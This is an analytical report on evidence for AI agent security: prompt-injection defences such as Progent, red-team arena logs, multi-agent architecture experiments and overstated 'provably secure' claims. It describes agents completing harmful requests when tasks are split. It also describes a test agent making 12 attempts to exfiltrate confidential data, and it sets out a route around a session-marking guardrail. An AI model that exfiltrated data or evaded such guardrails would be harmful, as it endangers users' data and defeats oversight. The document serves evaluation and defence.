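The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke mostly work by making the model resist malicious text or by detecting it. Progent instead checks the agent's tool calls against rules, so an attacker has to do more than fool a model. In the June 2026 test by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get past it succeeded 2.6% of the time.

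The average hides large differences between the three simulated workplaces:

| Attack success rate | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The office tasks can't show whether Progent works, because the model ignored the planted instructions there even without a defence. The undefended agent is a positive control, so a defence can be tested only where the attack succeeds against that agent. The standard attack did succeed in the other two workplaces, so the drop in its success rate with Progent is convincing evidence that Progent works against that attack.

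Narisetty and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only against the defended agent, so it had no such control. They suspect that disguising the malicious request to get it past Progent also made the agent less likely to obey it. If the attack would often have failed without Progent too, the 2.6% is weak evidence about the defence. Running the attack against the undefended agent would have helped to settle this.

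They also acknowledge that they tried only one hand-written adaptive attack on one weak model, with eight user tasks per workplace. They didn't test attacks that use only permitted tool calls, the obvious way round a system of rules. Repeating the experiment three times gave similar results, but that doesn't show what a better attacker would do. Progent's own developers also found low rates under adaptive attack, between about 0.5% and 4.2%, with a stronger model. Progent has so far done better than the twelve defences, but against much weaker attackers.

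It also made the agent less useful. Under the standard attack, the agent completed 45.2% of its tasks without Progent and 27.1% with it.

### Can anyone correct for unequal effort?

As Progent and the twelve defences show, red-team logs are usually hard to compare because one system has faced a determined, well-funded attacker and the system with the better record hasn't.

If the logs differ only in the number of attempts, we can often correct for the difference. In the Arena, Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 19,600. Dividing successes by attempts is a fair first correction, because successes rose roughly in line with attempts. Even if that correction is off, Opus 4.5 would match Gemini's 8.5% after the same number of attempts only if about 21% of the additional 7,600 succeeded, which is about forty times its actual rate. That is hard to believe, so the unequal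 number of attempts doesn't explain the gap.

The correction is less reliable for small differences or short campaigns. Several Arena models began to fail faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because one participant found a working attack and others reused it. A log that stopped at 3,000 attempts would have missed this. The gap between Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Haiku 4.5 (1.3%) could easily reflect which participants attacked which model.

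A comparison doesn't need correcting for unequal attacker effort if the system that faced the stronger attackers also failed less often, since equal effort would probably only increase its lead.

A difference in the attackers' skill or knowledge is much harder to correct for, because nobody knows what more skilled or better-informed attackers would have found. No formula can convert 6,000 emails from strangers who got no replies into the equivalent of one month's work by a team like Nasr's. Replaying one system's logged attacks against the other helps a little, but it favours whichever system the attackers hadn't studied. Replay would also have missed the new attacks that raised the attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%.

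It is better to equalize effort across models in advance. The Arena partly did this by hiding the models' names, listing them in a different order for each participant and making the default choice effectively random. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. But participants could still choose their targets, so skilled attackers may have spent more time on some models than on others.

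A stricter test would assign teams to systems at random and give each team the same time, money and information about the defence. It shouldn't fix the number of attempts, because locking attackers out after ten failures is a defence that should count in a system's favour. If each campaign counts as one trial, the formula for comparing two failure rates gives a rough estimate of how many campaigns are needed. Distinguishing a system that 90% of teams can break from one that 50% can break takes about 13 campaigns per system. Distinguishing 90% from 80% takes about 155 per system, which is more than most buyers could pay for.

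## Do experiments show that some architectures are safer than others?

One way to compare architectures is to put the same model into several of them, run the same tasks in each and count the failures. This costs less than assigning equal red teams to every system. Six studies published between November 2025 and November 2026 did roughly this. Their results differ on which design is safest, and depend on the model, the task and the wording of the agents' instructions at least as much as on how the agents are arranged.

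### Does dividing the work make misuse easier?

Suppose a dishonest employee asks the firm's agent to write and send a fraudulent email. A single agent receives the whole request and may refuse it. If an orchestrator splits the job among specialist agents, the one that fills in form fields may not detect anything wrong with its part.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens. It ran harmful requests from three existing test suites on 13 architectures, mostly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The user is the attacker in every test. The architectures differ in how many agents they have, which agents communicate, and what each agent can remember.

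In the "stepwise" architecture, an orchestrator gives one executor a single action at a time and looks at the result before choosing the next. The table shows the share of harmful tasks completed, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts using Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Test | Single agent | Stepwise orchestration |
|---|---|---|
| Browser (100 tasks) | 10.0% (5.5% to 17.4%) | 3.0% (1.0% to 8.5%) |
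| Writing malicious code (160 tasks) | 9.4% (5.8% to 14.9%) | 25.0% (18.9% to 32.2%) |
| Desktop (44 tasks) | 4.5% (1.3% to 15.1%) | 2.3% (0.4% to 11.8%) |

Stepwise orchestration looks safer in the browser but more dangerous for code. The code result is solid, with a 95% interval for the difference of about 7 to 24 points, but the browser result is only suggestive because its interval runs from about zero to 15 points. Hagag and colleagues also spot-checked a sample of runs and found that the automatic judge had misclassified about 7% of them. They corrected those errors, but a similar error rate in the unchecked runs would be as large as the browser gap.

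The desktop result compares one completed task with the single agent's two. Detecting a real difference of that size in either direction, with the usual 80% power, would take about 1,000 tasks per architecture. The chain architecture, in which agents work in a fixed order, completed 7 of the 44 desktop tasks, but chance could explain even that larger difference from the single agent.

Larger differences appeared when several specialists shared the work. In the browser test, GPT-4o completed 38% of harmful tasks with two specialists, 27% with three and 31% with four. These architectures also completed slightly more harmless tasks than the single agent, so a buyer who tested only usefulness would have preferred them. How the specialists communicated mattered as well:

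| Architecture | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Four specialists under an orchestrator | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16.0% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Four specialists delegating to one another | 7.0% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The orchestrator was the worst of the three team designs in the browser test and had the lowest rate in the other two, though the desktop differences are again too small to trust.

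Hagag and colleagues think the harmful purpose gets lost when a task is split up. In the orchestrated designs, each specialist starts with an empty context and sees only the instruction it receives. But a lack of information can't be the whole explanation, because the browser rate was no better when all the agents could see the full history of the run (33%) than when they couldn't (31%).

### Centralised and decentralised systems

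In an earlier comparison, *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is safer to have one agent in charge. They ran GPT-4o in a single agent and in systems built with popular agent frameworks. In a centralised system an orchestrator assigns the work, and in a decentralised one the agents hand it to one another. The table gives the share of harmful tasks completed on four test suites. It leaves out a third centralised system, whose results are incomplete.

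| System | RedCode (running harmful code) | ASB (injected instructions) | SafeArena (websites) | AgentHarm (tools) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5% | 81.5% | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Centralised, Magentic-One | 83.7% | 92.5% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Centralised, LangGraph | 52.8% | 75.6% | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| Decentralised, Swarm | 73.0% | 99.0% | 15.9% | 65.9% |
| Decentralised, LangGraph | 24.5% | 84.0% | 17.6% | 27.6% |

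Neither the centralised nor the decentralised family is safer. On RedCode, the two decentralised systems are almost 50 points apart, which is more than the gap between the single agent and any other system. A buyer therefore learns very little about a product's safety from knowing that it is "centralised".

The centralised LangGraph system completed fewer harmful tasks than the single agent on all four suites, which seems to contradict the worry about dividing up work, but on RedCode this was because it failed more often. It refused only 12% of the RedCode requests and tried and failed on 35%, while the single agent refused 28% and failed on 10%. A more competent model in the same architecture might have finished those tasks. On SafeArena and AgentHarm the system refused more often than the single agent, so the advantage there looks real. Arora and colleagues don't report how many harmless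 tasks each system completed, which would help to separate caution from incompetence.

They also blame some failures on splitting up tasks. Magentic-One's web agent receives instructions as small as a single click, and in 66% of SafeArena runs no agent in that system objected. LangGraph delegates larger pieces of work, and no agent objected in 30% of its runs. This difference in task size may explain the gap between the two orchestrators, but the single agent saw the whole task and still completed more harmful SafeArena tasks than either.

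The results in this table can't validly be combined with those in the previous one. A single GPT-4o agent completed 62.5% of the RedCode tasks here and 9.4% of those that Hagag and colleagues used, because one part of RedCode tests running harmful code and the other tests writing it.

### When the scaffold changes the test

In all these experiments, the system as a whole received the same request and did the same job, but a scaffold can also change the test question.

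In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) publicly registered the hypotheses and main analysis, then tested six models from early 2026 in four set-ups and scored 60,112 answers. The questions test for social bias, belief in common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to think) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

The first set-up sends each question straight to the model. A ReAct scaffold lets the model reason and use simple tools in a loop. In the multi-agent set-up, one copy of the model drafts an answer, a second criticises it, and the first revises it. In map-reduce, the model breaks the question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate call, and combines the results.

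| Set-up | Safe answers | Difference from direct, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent with critic | 75.0% | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 (−8.1 to −6.4) |

Gringras set a two-point margin in advance, and both ReAct and the critic fell within it. This is a rare case of researchers showing that one set-up is "as safe as" another, because most studies only fail to find a difference.

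However, the averages include gains and losses that offset each other. With the critic, truthful answers rose by 4 points, but accuracy fell from 85% to 68% on bias questions where the passage stated the answer. This is probably because the critic was told to look for bias, which made the model more likely to answer that it couldn't tell.

Map-reduce looks clearly worse, but much of the drop comes from missing answer options. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the options usually disappeared when the model broke up a question. Gringras logged 150 map-reduce runs and found options in half of the original questions, but in only 8 of the 423 calls that answered sub-questions. The calls without options answered open questions, and the final call, which still had the options, had to turn those answers into a choice. The direct and map-reduce set-ups were therefore given partly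 different tests.

Gringras tested how much this mattered by putting the options back into every call and repeating 200 bias and misconception questions on five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4. Restoring the options also changed the prompts, so we can't tell from this comparison exactly how much of the loss was due to the test and how much to worse reasoning.

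Removing the multiple-choice options can also raise scores. In a separate experiment, models scored about 5 to 20 points higher on open-ended versions of the bias, misconception and sycophancy questions. A model judge scored the open-ended answers and a program scored the multiple-choice ones, so some of that gap may come from the scoring. Either way, changing the format can change a safety score more than adding ReAct or a critic does.

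Gringras also calculated that the scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1%. Architecture could still matter despite the scaffold's small share, partly because the benchmarks differ enormously in difficulty. When asked directly, models gave safe answers to 91% of the bias questions but only 34% of the sycophancy questions. A scaffold can also help one model and hurt another, and those effects partly cancel. The two percentages do show that a combined "safety score" depends heavily on which tests it includes.

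The experiment is also a long way from an email agent. The models answered questions and had no way to send or delete anything.

### Teams of agents without an attacker

Two recent studies looked at AI teams that cause harm nobody wants. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the experiment measured which goal each system gave up.

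The teams usually gave up more of the safety goal. Their programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's did, by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 12 to 17 |

The news task was to write a program that recommends articles, in a setting where misinformation attracts the most readers. The last column shows how much more misinformation the teams' programs recommended. The four larger gaps all lie in the same range. Mythos Preview has the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a buyer couldn't have used one result to predict the other.

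Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each programmer finishes an assigned part and nobody checks the whole. The single agent did 24 points better than the team on average, but the difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the language model that labelled those behaviours from the transcripts was also given the outcome of each run. It had to quote evidence for every label, but the outcomes may still have made it more likely to find carelessness in the bad runs.

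The teams' programs also tended to cost less, since treating fewer patients saves money. If cost counts too, neither system dominates the other.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied a different kind of team, in which each agent works for a different person and the agents share a scarce resource. They compared these teams with a single coordinator acting for everyone, across 77 scenarios in four settings. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result when researchers shared a computing budget, and the team achieved 30%. When programmers shared a queue for merging code, the coordinator achieved 92% and the team 81%. In a fully booked clinic, the coordinator found an urgent patient a slot in time and rebooked the displaced patient in 84% of cases, and the team did so in 71%.

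In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed a group order or booking, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did. The agents had nearly always sent the request to the agent responsible for ordering, but that agent often acted before reading its messages, so it had the request in context only about half to two thirds of the time when it placed the order.

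Many of these failures are about efficiency, though a missed urgent appointment is clearly a harm. A coordinator also has a risk that Paliskara and colleagues didn't measure. Because it holds everyone's requests, an attacker who hijacked it could reach all of them.

### Is it the architecture or the instructions?

When researchers change an architecture, they almost always change its prompts too. An orchestrator needs instructions about delegating, and a critic needs to know what to criticise. Gringras says that the main experiment can't separate the effects of a scaffold's structure from those of its internal prompts. Hagag and colleagues kept safety instructions out of all their prompts, which removes one difference. But they told their browser orchestrator to give specialists specific instructions, which has no equivalent for a single agent.

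Changing only the agents' instructions can reverse a ranking. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues kept the team's arrangement the same but told its agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, passing the coordinator's 84.3%, and the Sonnet 5 team also overtook its coordinator. This doesn't show that teams are better, because the coordinators weren't given the new instructions.

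Srinivasan and colleagues avoided that mistake by also testing a single agent that they had told to take responsibility for safety. They then tried to make the team safer. Group chat and peer review didn't reliably help. The most effective change was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's code. In the sepsis task, the team with this change did 32 points better than the ordinary team, while the single agent did 24 points better. The difference between these two nine-agent teams, which ran on the same model, was therefore larger than the difference between the ordinary team and the single agent.

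The most direct evidence comes from a smaller experiment in which Gringras kept the sequence of four calls the same and changed only the wording. Replacing a minimal review prompt with an aggressive warning about bias lowered accuracy on 300 bias questions for all six models, by 1 point (Opus 4.6) to 23 points (Mistral Large 2). Aggressive warnings about misconceptions raised accuracy on 300 misconception questions by 1 to 12 points. Many of the architectural effects in these studies are no larger than these effects of wording.

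Two scaffolds with the same name can also behave differently. On 50 bias questions with DeepSeek, the map-reduce scaffold that Gringras wrote lowered accuracy by 28 points. A map-reduce chain built in LangChain lowered it by 4 points, and in that version the agents answering sub-questions could still see the original question.

### What happens when only the order changes

In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents (a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate) consider invented loan applications in turn. Each agent saw what the earlier ones had written, and the last one decided. The researchers changed only the structure, trying all 24 possible orders with the same model, prompts and 5,760 applications.

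With a small model, the share of loans approved ranged from 67% when the risk manager spoke first to over 95% when the data scientist did. The size of the effect is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives a spread of 59 points for small models and two different figures for large ones, 14 points and more than 21. Changing the speaking order also changes who makes the final decision, so the results may reflect the last speaker's power to decide as well as the first speaker's influence.

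Still, this is the clearest sign in the six studies that structure alone makes a difference. It is less informative about safety, because whether a loan is approved doesn't show whether anyone was harmed or protected.

Bajaj and colleagues go further and argue that safety depends on how the agents are arranged and not on the model's weights, but their own results contradict this. When four agents voted separately and a judge made the decision, a system using a small Llama model approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores and all of the others. The same arrangement with a much larger Llama model distinguished more between the two groups, approving 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores.

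### Model and architecture interact

Two factors interact when the size or direction of one factor's effect depends on the other. The sharpest example is sycophancy under map-reduce. When Gringras asked directly, Opus 4.6 resisted agreeing with the user 49.0% of the time and Llama 4 only 11.0%. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points to 32.2% and Llama 4 rose by 18.8 points to 29.8%. The two changes differ by 35.6 points, but map-reduce made almost no difference on average across the five models in that test (+0.4 points).

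The browser test by Hagag and colleagues shows the same thing for harmful requests. Each cell covers 100 tasks, so each figure is both the number and the percentage of harmful tasks completed.

| Model | Single agent | Stepwise | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 9 | 11 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 3 | 38 |
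| Llama 70B | 27 | 31 | 42 |

Stepwise orchestration helped GPT-4o but not Qwen3-VL or Llama 70B. Using two specialists quadrupled the rate for Qwen3-VL and barely affected GPT-5.4. A firm trying to prevent this sort of misuse would gain more by switching from Qwen3-VL to GPT-5.4 than by choosing the best architecture for Qwen3-VL.

As models improve, the problem may disappear for openly harmful requests in the browser. GPT-5.4 also wrote almost none of the malicious code under any architecture, although it completed between 3 and 7 of the 44 desktop tasks, with no clear pattern. The problem seems to persist for teams without an attacker, since Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, had the largest sepsis gap.

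### What is left of a ranking

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies measure different harms. An architecture can, without contradiction, make an agent easier to misuse, have no effect on how it answers questions about bias, and help several users share a budget. None of the six studies tests indirect prompt injection, since the injected instructions in ASB were part of the user's own prompt. A firm worried about malicious instructions in emails therefore can't use any of them to rank architectures.

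Two narrow rankings hold up fairly well. In the browser test, with all six models, a single agent completed fewer harmful tasks than two specialists under an orchestrator. The gap was tiny for the two GPT-5 models, but it is unlikely to be due to chance for GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL and Llama 70B. In the two programming tasks, a team with written safety requirements and one agent in charge of safety generally beat the same team without them. The team with these safeguards matched the single agent on the sepsis task with all five models, and came close on the news task with every model except Opus 4.6.

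Broader rankings of architectures do not hold across systems and tasks. Single agents were not safer than the centralised LangGraph system on four test suites, at least if safety means completing fewer harmful tasks. Orchestrators were safer than chains on coding tasks but less safe on browser tasks.

Some of these results fit the principle that a system is safer when some part of it sees the whole task and has the authority to stop it. The specialists see only one click at a time, and in some teams nobody tests the finished program. Other results don't fit. Sharing the full history didn't help the browser specialists. In the clinic, the Opus 5 agent dealing with an urgent patient often had every relevant fact and still didn't book the appointment. The large models in the loan experiment agreed with the agents before them more than 99.9% of the time. The principle is useful for finding weak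 points in a design, but a buyer can't use it to decide which of two products is safer.

### How to isolate the effect of architecture

A better experiment would change one part of the structure at a time. Hagag and colleagues came closest by varying only what agents could remember. With GPT-4o, full shared memory changed the rate of completed harmful tasks by at most about 6 percentage points in any test, and none of those changes was large enough to rule out chance.

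Some prompts have to change with the structure, however, because an agent can't delegate to specialists it doesn't know about. Researchers can get around this by having many people build each architecture. Gringras collected 60,112 answers from a single version of each scaffold, so the sample size for a claim about map-reduce in general is closer to one. The narrow interval around −7.3 points describes only the version tested, and the much smaller drop with LangChain suggests that other versions could fall well outside it.

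Suppose ten teams of engineers each built both a single agent and an orchestrated system, using the same model, tools, safety instructions and budget for model calls. If the orchestrated system did worse for at least nine of the ten teams, chance would be a poor explanation, because ten coin tosses produce at least nine heads or at least nine tails only about 2% of the time. The experiment would still need to be repeated with several models, since a result for one may reverse for another.

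Scores should be based on what the system did to a mailbox or a file, so that losing a list of answer options isn't mistaken for a loss of safety. Refusals, failed attempts and completed harms should be counted separately, and the tests should include harmless tasks. Attackers should also be able to adapt to each design, which they couldn't do in these studies.

A firm choosing between two finished products doesn't need most of this. Each product combines an architecture, prompts and a model, so the firm can compare the two products directly on its own tasks. It needs the larger experiment only if it wants to know whether the architecture was the reason one of them did better, for example because it plans to build its own.

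## Where does proof-like language go beyond the evidence?

Theorems, tests, red-team logs and experiments each support a limited claim, but people often describe the results in words that suggest a much broader proof. The CaMeL paper is titled *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, although its developers hadn't proved that the system's interpreter enforces its policies. A headline suggested that Opus 5 "may have solved" attacks on browser agents, based on one company's test. A buyer comparing two agents has to work out what such words mean, because the vendor that sounds more certain may have weaker evidence.

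### Nine strong words

| Word | What it asserts | Evidence that would support it | Wording for weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provably | A stated property follows from stated assumptions | A theorem, and a check that the installed agent meets its assumptions | "We proved this for a simplified model of the agent" |
| Guaranteed | The harm won't happen, or someone will pay if it does | A proof that covers the running system, or a contract | "We designed the agent to prevent this, and it failed in 3 of 500 tests" |
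| Formally verified | Someone proved that particular code meets a written specification | The code version, the specification, the proof and a list of what it takes for granted | "We verified the policy checker but not the tools" |
| Deterministic | The same input always produces the same result | Code that uses no randomness | "Fixed rules decide each call, and we may have missed cases" |
| By design | The structure prevents the harm, whatever the model does | A subset argument or a proof that no route to the harm remains | "The design closes this route" |
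| Eliminates | The failure rate is now zero | Removal of every action the harm requires, or a proof | "Successful attacks fell from 40 to 1 per 1,000" |
| Solved | Nobody needs to work on the problem any more | A proof whose assumptions hold in use, or years of failure by strong adaptive attackers | "This attacker had no success in 129 scenarios" |
| Certified | An independent body checked the system against a published standard | The certificate, with its scope, date and product version | "We assessed the agent ourselves" |
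| 100% | Every case in a stated set came out right | The set, the number of cases and the scoring rule | "It blocked all 24 attacks we tried" |

Some of these words also have a weaker meaning. A commercial guarantee is a promise to remedy problems, so a vendor can honestly guarantee an agent that sometimes fails. In machine-learning research, a "certified" defence usually comes with a mathematical proof that small changes to an input can't change the output, but an outside body may not have reviewed it.

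"Deterministic" probably misleads people most, because it sounds like praise. A send function that rejects every address containing the letter q is deterministic. So is a language model that falls for the same planted instruction every time. Determinism helps testers reproduce a failure and confirm that they have fixed it, but it doesn't make a rule good.

### Six ways to claim too much

- **From a theorem about a model to the product.** A proof covers a mathematical description, while the buyer installs software.
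- **From one property to safety in general.** An agent that provably leaks nothing may still delete the manager's files.
- **From a deterministic check to a correct policy.** A runtime monitor can apply a rule perfectly while the rule lets the salary list out.
- **From tested attacks to all attacks.** The next attacker may try something that isn't in the suite.
- **From "no failure found" to "no failure possible".** Auto mode's clean test, for example, still left room for a failure rate of a few percent.
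- **From "better than before" to "safest".** A vendor that halves its leak rate has beaten its own last version, but perhaps not its rivals.

It can be hard to notice when a claim about a product goes further than the theorem behind it, because everyone involved may have worked carefully. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break a verified version of zlib, a compression library, by fuzzing it (feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs). This exposed a buffer overflow, a memory error that attackers can often exploit. The error was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run, so it didn't contradict the proof about zlib, but anyone who ran the program would have run the faulty runtime too.

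Some developers make clear what each of their proofs covers. The company blog post *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, about blockchain software, stresses that one of its proofs concerns a model of the balance checks, "not the actual code". It then reports a later proof that the C++ function behaves like the model.

Readers can also identify the assumptions behind a claim themselves. When a developer announced that it had verified "the correctness of the entire core" of a system called SP1 Hypercube, the Ethereum Foundation listed what else one has to trust for the claim to follow. It also pointed out that a weaker statement with more assumptions can still be useful, because security staff can use it to focus on the parts the proofs don't cover.

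As AI makes proofs easier to produce, buyers will more often need to check what a claim of formal verification covers. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, welcomes the trend but observes that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that verified systems can still have bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, recently had Opus 5.5 write a formal description of the code for the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. This produced 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells verification, call the result good news in *The proof is in the spec* but explain that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct. Some readers had concluded that verification now took only a prompt. The fixes therefore don't justify a vendor's calling an agent built on the SDK formally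 verified.

### Four theorems and 24 attacks

Two papers from 2026 show how exact and inflated wording can appear side by side. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, describe a system in which every request inside an agent carries a digital signature, a record of the request it came from, and a policy. The policy has three parts: allowed resources A, denied resources D, and constraints C, such as "read only". When one request leads to another, the system combines the existing policy with the policy for the new request:

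A′ = A₁ ∩ A₂, D′ = D₁ ∪ D₂, C′ = the stricter of C₁ and C₂

An enforcement point outside the model checks the signature and the policy before each tool call.

The paper has four theorems: permissions never grow from one request to the next, a denied resource stays denied, a chain of requests can't exceed a fixed length, and no later request can reach a resource that the original request denies. All four follow almost immediately from the construction, since the intersection of two sets can't contain anything that either set lacks. This simplicity makes the mechanism easier to check. For example, if the office manager's request denies access to the payroll folder, no chain of tool calls can open it, whatever instructions the model reads in a malicious email.

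Much of the wording fits these results. Rajagopalan and Rao write that "derived prompts cannot escalate privileges", which is what they proved. They describe the agent's stored history as "tamper-evident", which is accurate because a chain of cryptographic hashes reveals changes but doesn't prevent them.

Elsewhere they write that the last theorem prevents attacks that combine "benign operations" to achieve "forbidden outcomes", but the theorem covers only forbidden resources. An agent that may read the calendar and write to suppliers can send a supplier the whole calendar without using a forbidden resource. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looks up a salary and tries to email it. The enforcement point blocks the email because the original policy denied emailing salary data, so the protection depended on someone having thought to forbid that action.

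The signatures have a similar limit, since they show which agent issued a request but not why. If a planted instruction causes the model to write to a supplier, the agent signs that request like any other. The abstract's claim that "even adversarial agents cannot violate organizational policies" is therefore true only if "policies" means the rules as written. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge in the body of the paper that the protections don't "prevent misuse of legitimate permissions" and that a bad policy gives bad results.

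The paper's subtitle is "Deterministic Security for Non-Deterministic AI". That description fits the signature and policy checks, but five of the paper's 24 attacks rephrase a forbidden request in innocent words. The main defence against those is a language model that compares the request with the user's original one. One of the paper's tables labels this layer "Advisory", while another lists the guarantee against rephrasing as cryptographic. Rajagopalan and Rao argue that the model's score is deterministic, but a score that is the same every time can still be wrong.

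The evidence for "100% detection" is weaker than the evidence for the theorems. The 24 attacks fall into six categories that the paper calls exhaustive. Even if they are, each category contains countless possible attacks, and the paper lists only three to five of each. If the 24 were a random sample of real attacks, the 95% upper bound on the share that go undetected would be about 12%. The researchers selected the 24, so even that bound doesn't apply to real attacks. The paper also reports "zero false positives" without saying how many harmless requests were tested, and leaves the full details for a later version.

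An accurate summary would be nearly as short as the original: the system blocked all 24 attacks tried, and a request can't gain permissions its parent lacked as long as every call passes through the enforcement point and the cryptography and agent registry remain secure. The wording matters to buyers as well as researchers, because the implementation extends a platform from Rajagopalan's company, MACAW Security.

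### What "provably secure" covers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, put a solver between the agent and its tools. The agent has to state each action in a fixed format, and ordinary code translates the statement into logic. An SMT solver, the kind of program that Progent uses to compare rules, then checks whether three things can all be true together:

C = s ∧ j ∧ Φ

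Here, s is the current state, j is the proposed action and Φ is a set of safety rules, which the paper calls axioms. If the three contradict one another, the guardrail blocks the action.

According to the theorem, if the starting state satisfies the axioms, every later state does too. The proof goes step by step. A blocked action changes nothing, so the state still satisfies the axioms. An allowed action leads to a state that the solver has found consistent with them.

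This argument holds only if the guardrail sees every action, the agent cannot alter the axioms, and each action has exactly the effects given in its logical description. Wu and colleagues call this last assumption "Structured Intent Fidelity". For an email agent, it assumes away much of the difficulty, because the description might name one recipient when the address is a mailing list with forty members.

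The description also has to fully determine the outcome. The solver looks for a consistent case, so it shows that a safe outcome is possible, not that every outcome is safe. In the paper's model these are equivalent, because the state and the action together determine what happens next. But if a description left open whether the mailing list includes an outsider, the solver could find a consistent case without one and allow the message.

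Wu and colleagues tested the guardrail on bank transfers with a daily limit of 500. In the attacks, the agent tried to split a large payment into small ones or raise the limit without the required privilege. The guardrail stopped every attack and allowed every harmless sequence with all five models that produced usable runs. The published percentages are consistent with 60 attacks and 30 harmless sequences per model. A rule checker that ignored earlier steps usually caught only half of the attacks, but this comparison mostly shows the value of keeping a running total. Ordinary code that added up the payments would also have stopped the split transfers.

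The researchers also tried a language model as judge. It caught between 43% and 100% of the attacks, depending on the model, and with Qwen3-Max it caught them all and raised no false alarms. The solver also scores 100% in that row of results. But the theorem behind the solver gives a reason to expect it to stop the next split payment too, and there is no such reason for the judge.

In a second test, an agent running Kimi K2.5 spent 12 rounds trying to move confidential data from an internal network to the public internet. Once the agent had read the data, the guardrail marked its session and blocked it from switching to the public network. The agent gave up, calling its position "a catch-22". Under the paper's axioms, no marked session can make that switch. But the mark applies to the session, not the data. If the agent could also save a copy in an ordinary folder, a later session might read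 the copy and send it out without breaking any of the five rules. Preventing that would require a sixth rule.

The abstract makes more qualified claims than the title. It limits the zero attack success rate to "the evaluated scenarios" and describes the formal foundation as conditional on explicit assumptions. Wu and colleagues present their experiments as illustrations. In discussing limitations, they explain that the verifier shows the absence of actions that violate the stated axioms "rather than the absence of unsafe behaviors".

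The paper's conclusion then drops it, stating that "all unsafe state transitions are systematically intercepted". In the theorem, "unsafe" means "breaks an axiom", but most readers will give the word its everyday meaning. The paper also presents the approach as a way to keep control of superintelligent AI, which goes far beyond its examples of a payment limit and a simulated office network.

### A claim that states its limits

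In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The result is easy to state precisely:

| Part of the claim | What the report establishes |
|---|---|
| Property | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion |
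| Programs | 239 test programs for the 123 libraries, as compiled code |
| Inputs | Any input under 64 MB |
| Environment | A mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives these bounds. The test programs come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Fuzzing tries many inputs, while the proofs cover every input up to the limit. The proofs also apply to the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs in the library.

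Each line of the table rules out a misreading. Each library has about two test programs, and it may contain functions that neither of them calls. Most office computers and servers don't use RISC-V processors, so a firm will probably run different compiled code. If the office manager's agent used one of these libraries to open attachments, the proof might show that no attachment can crash that component, but the agent could still send an attachment to the wrong customer.

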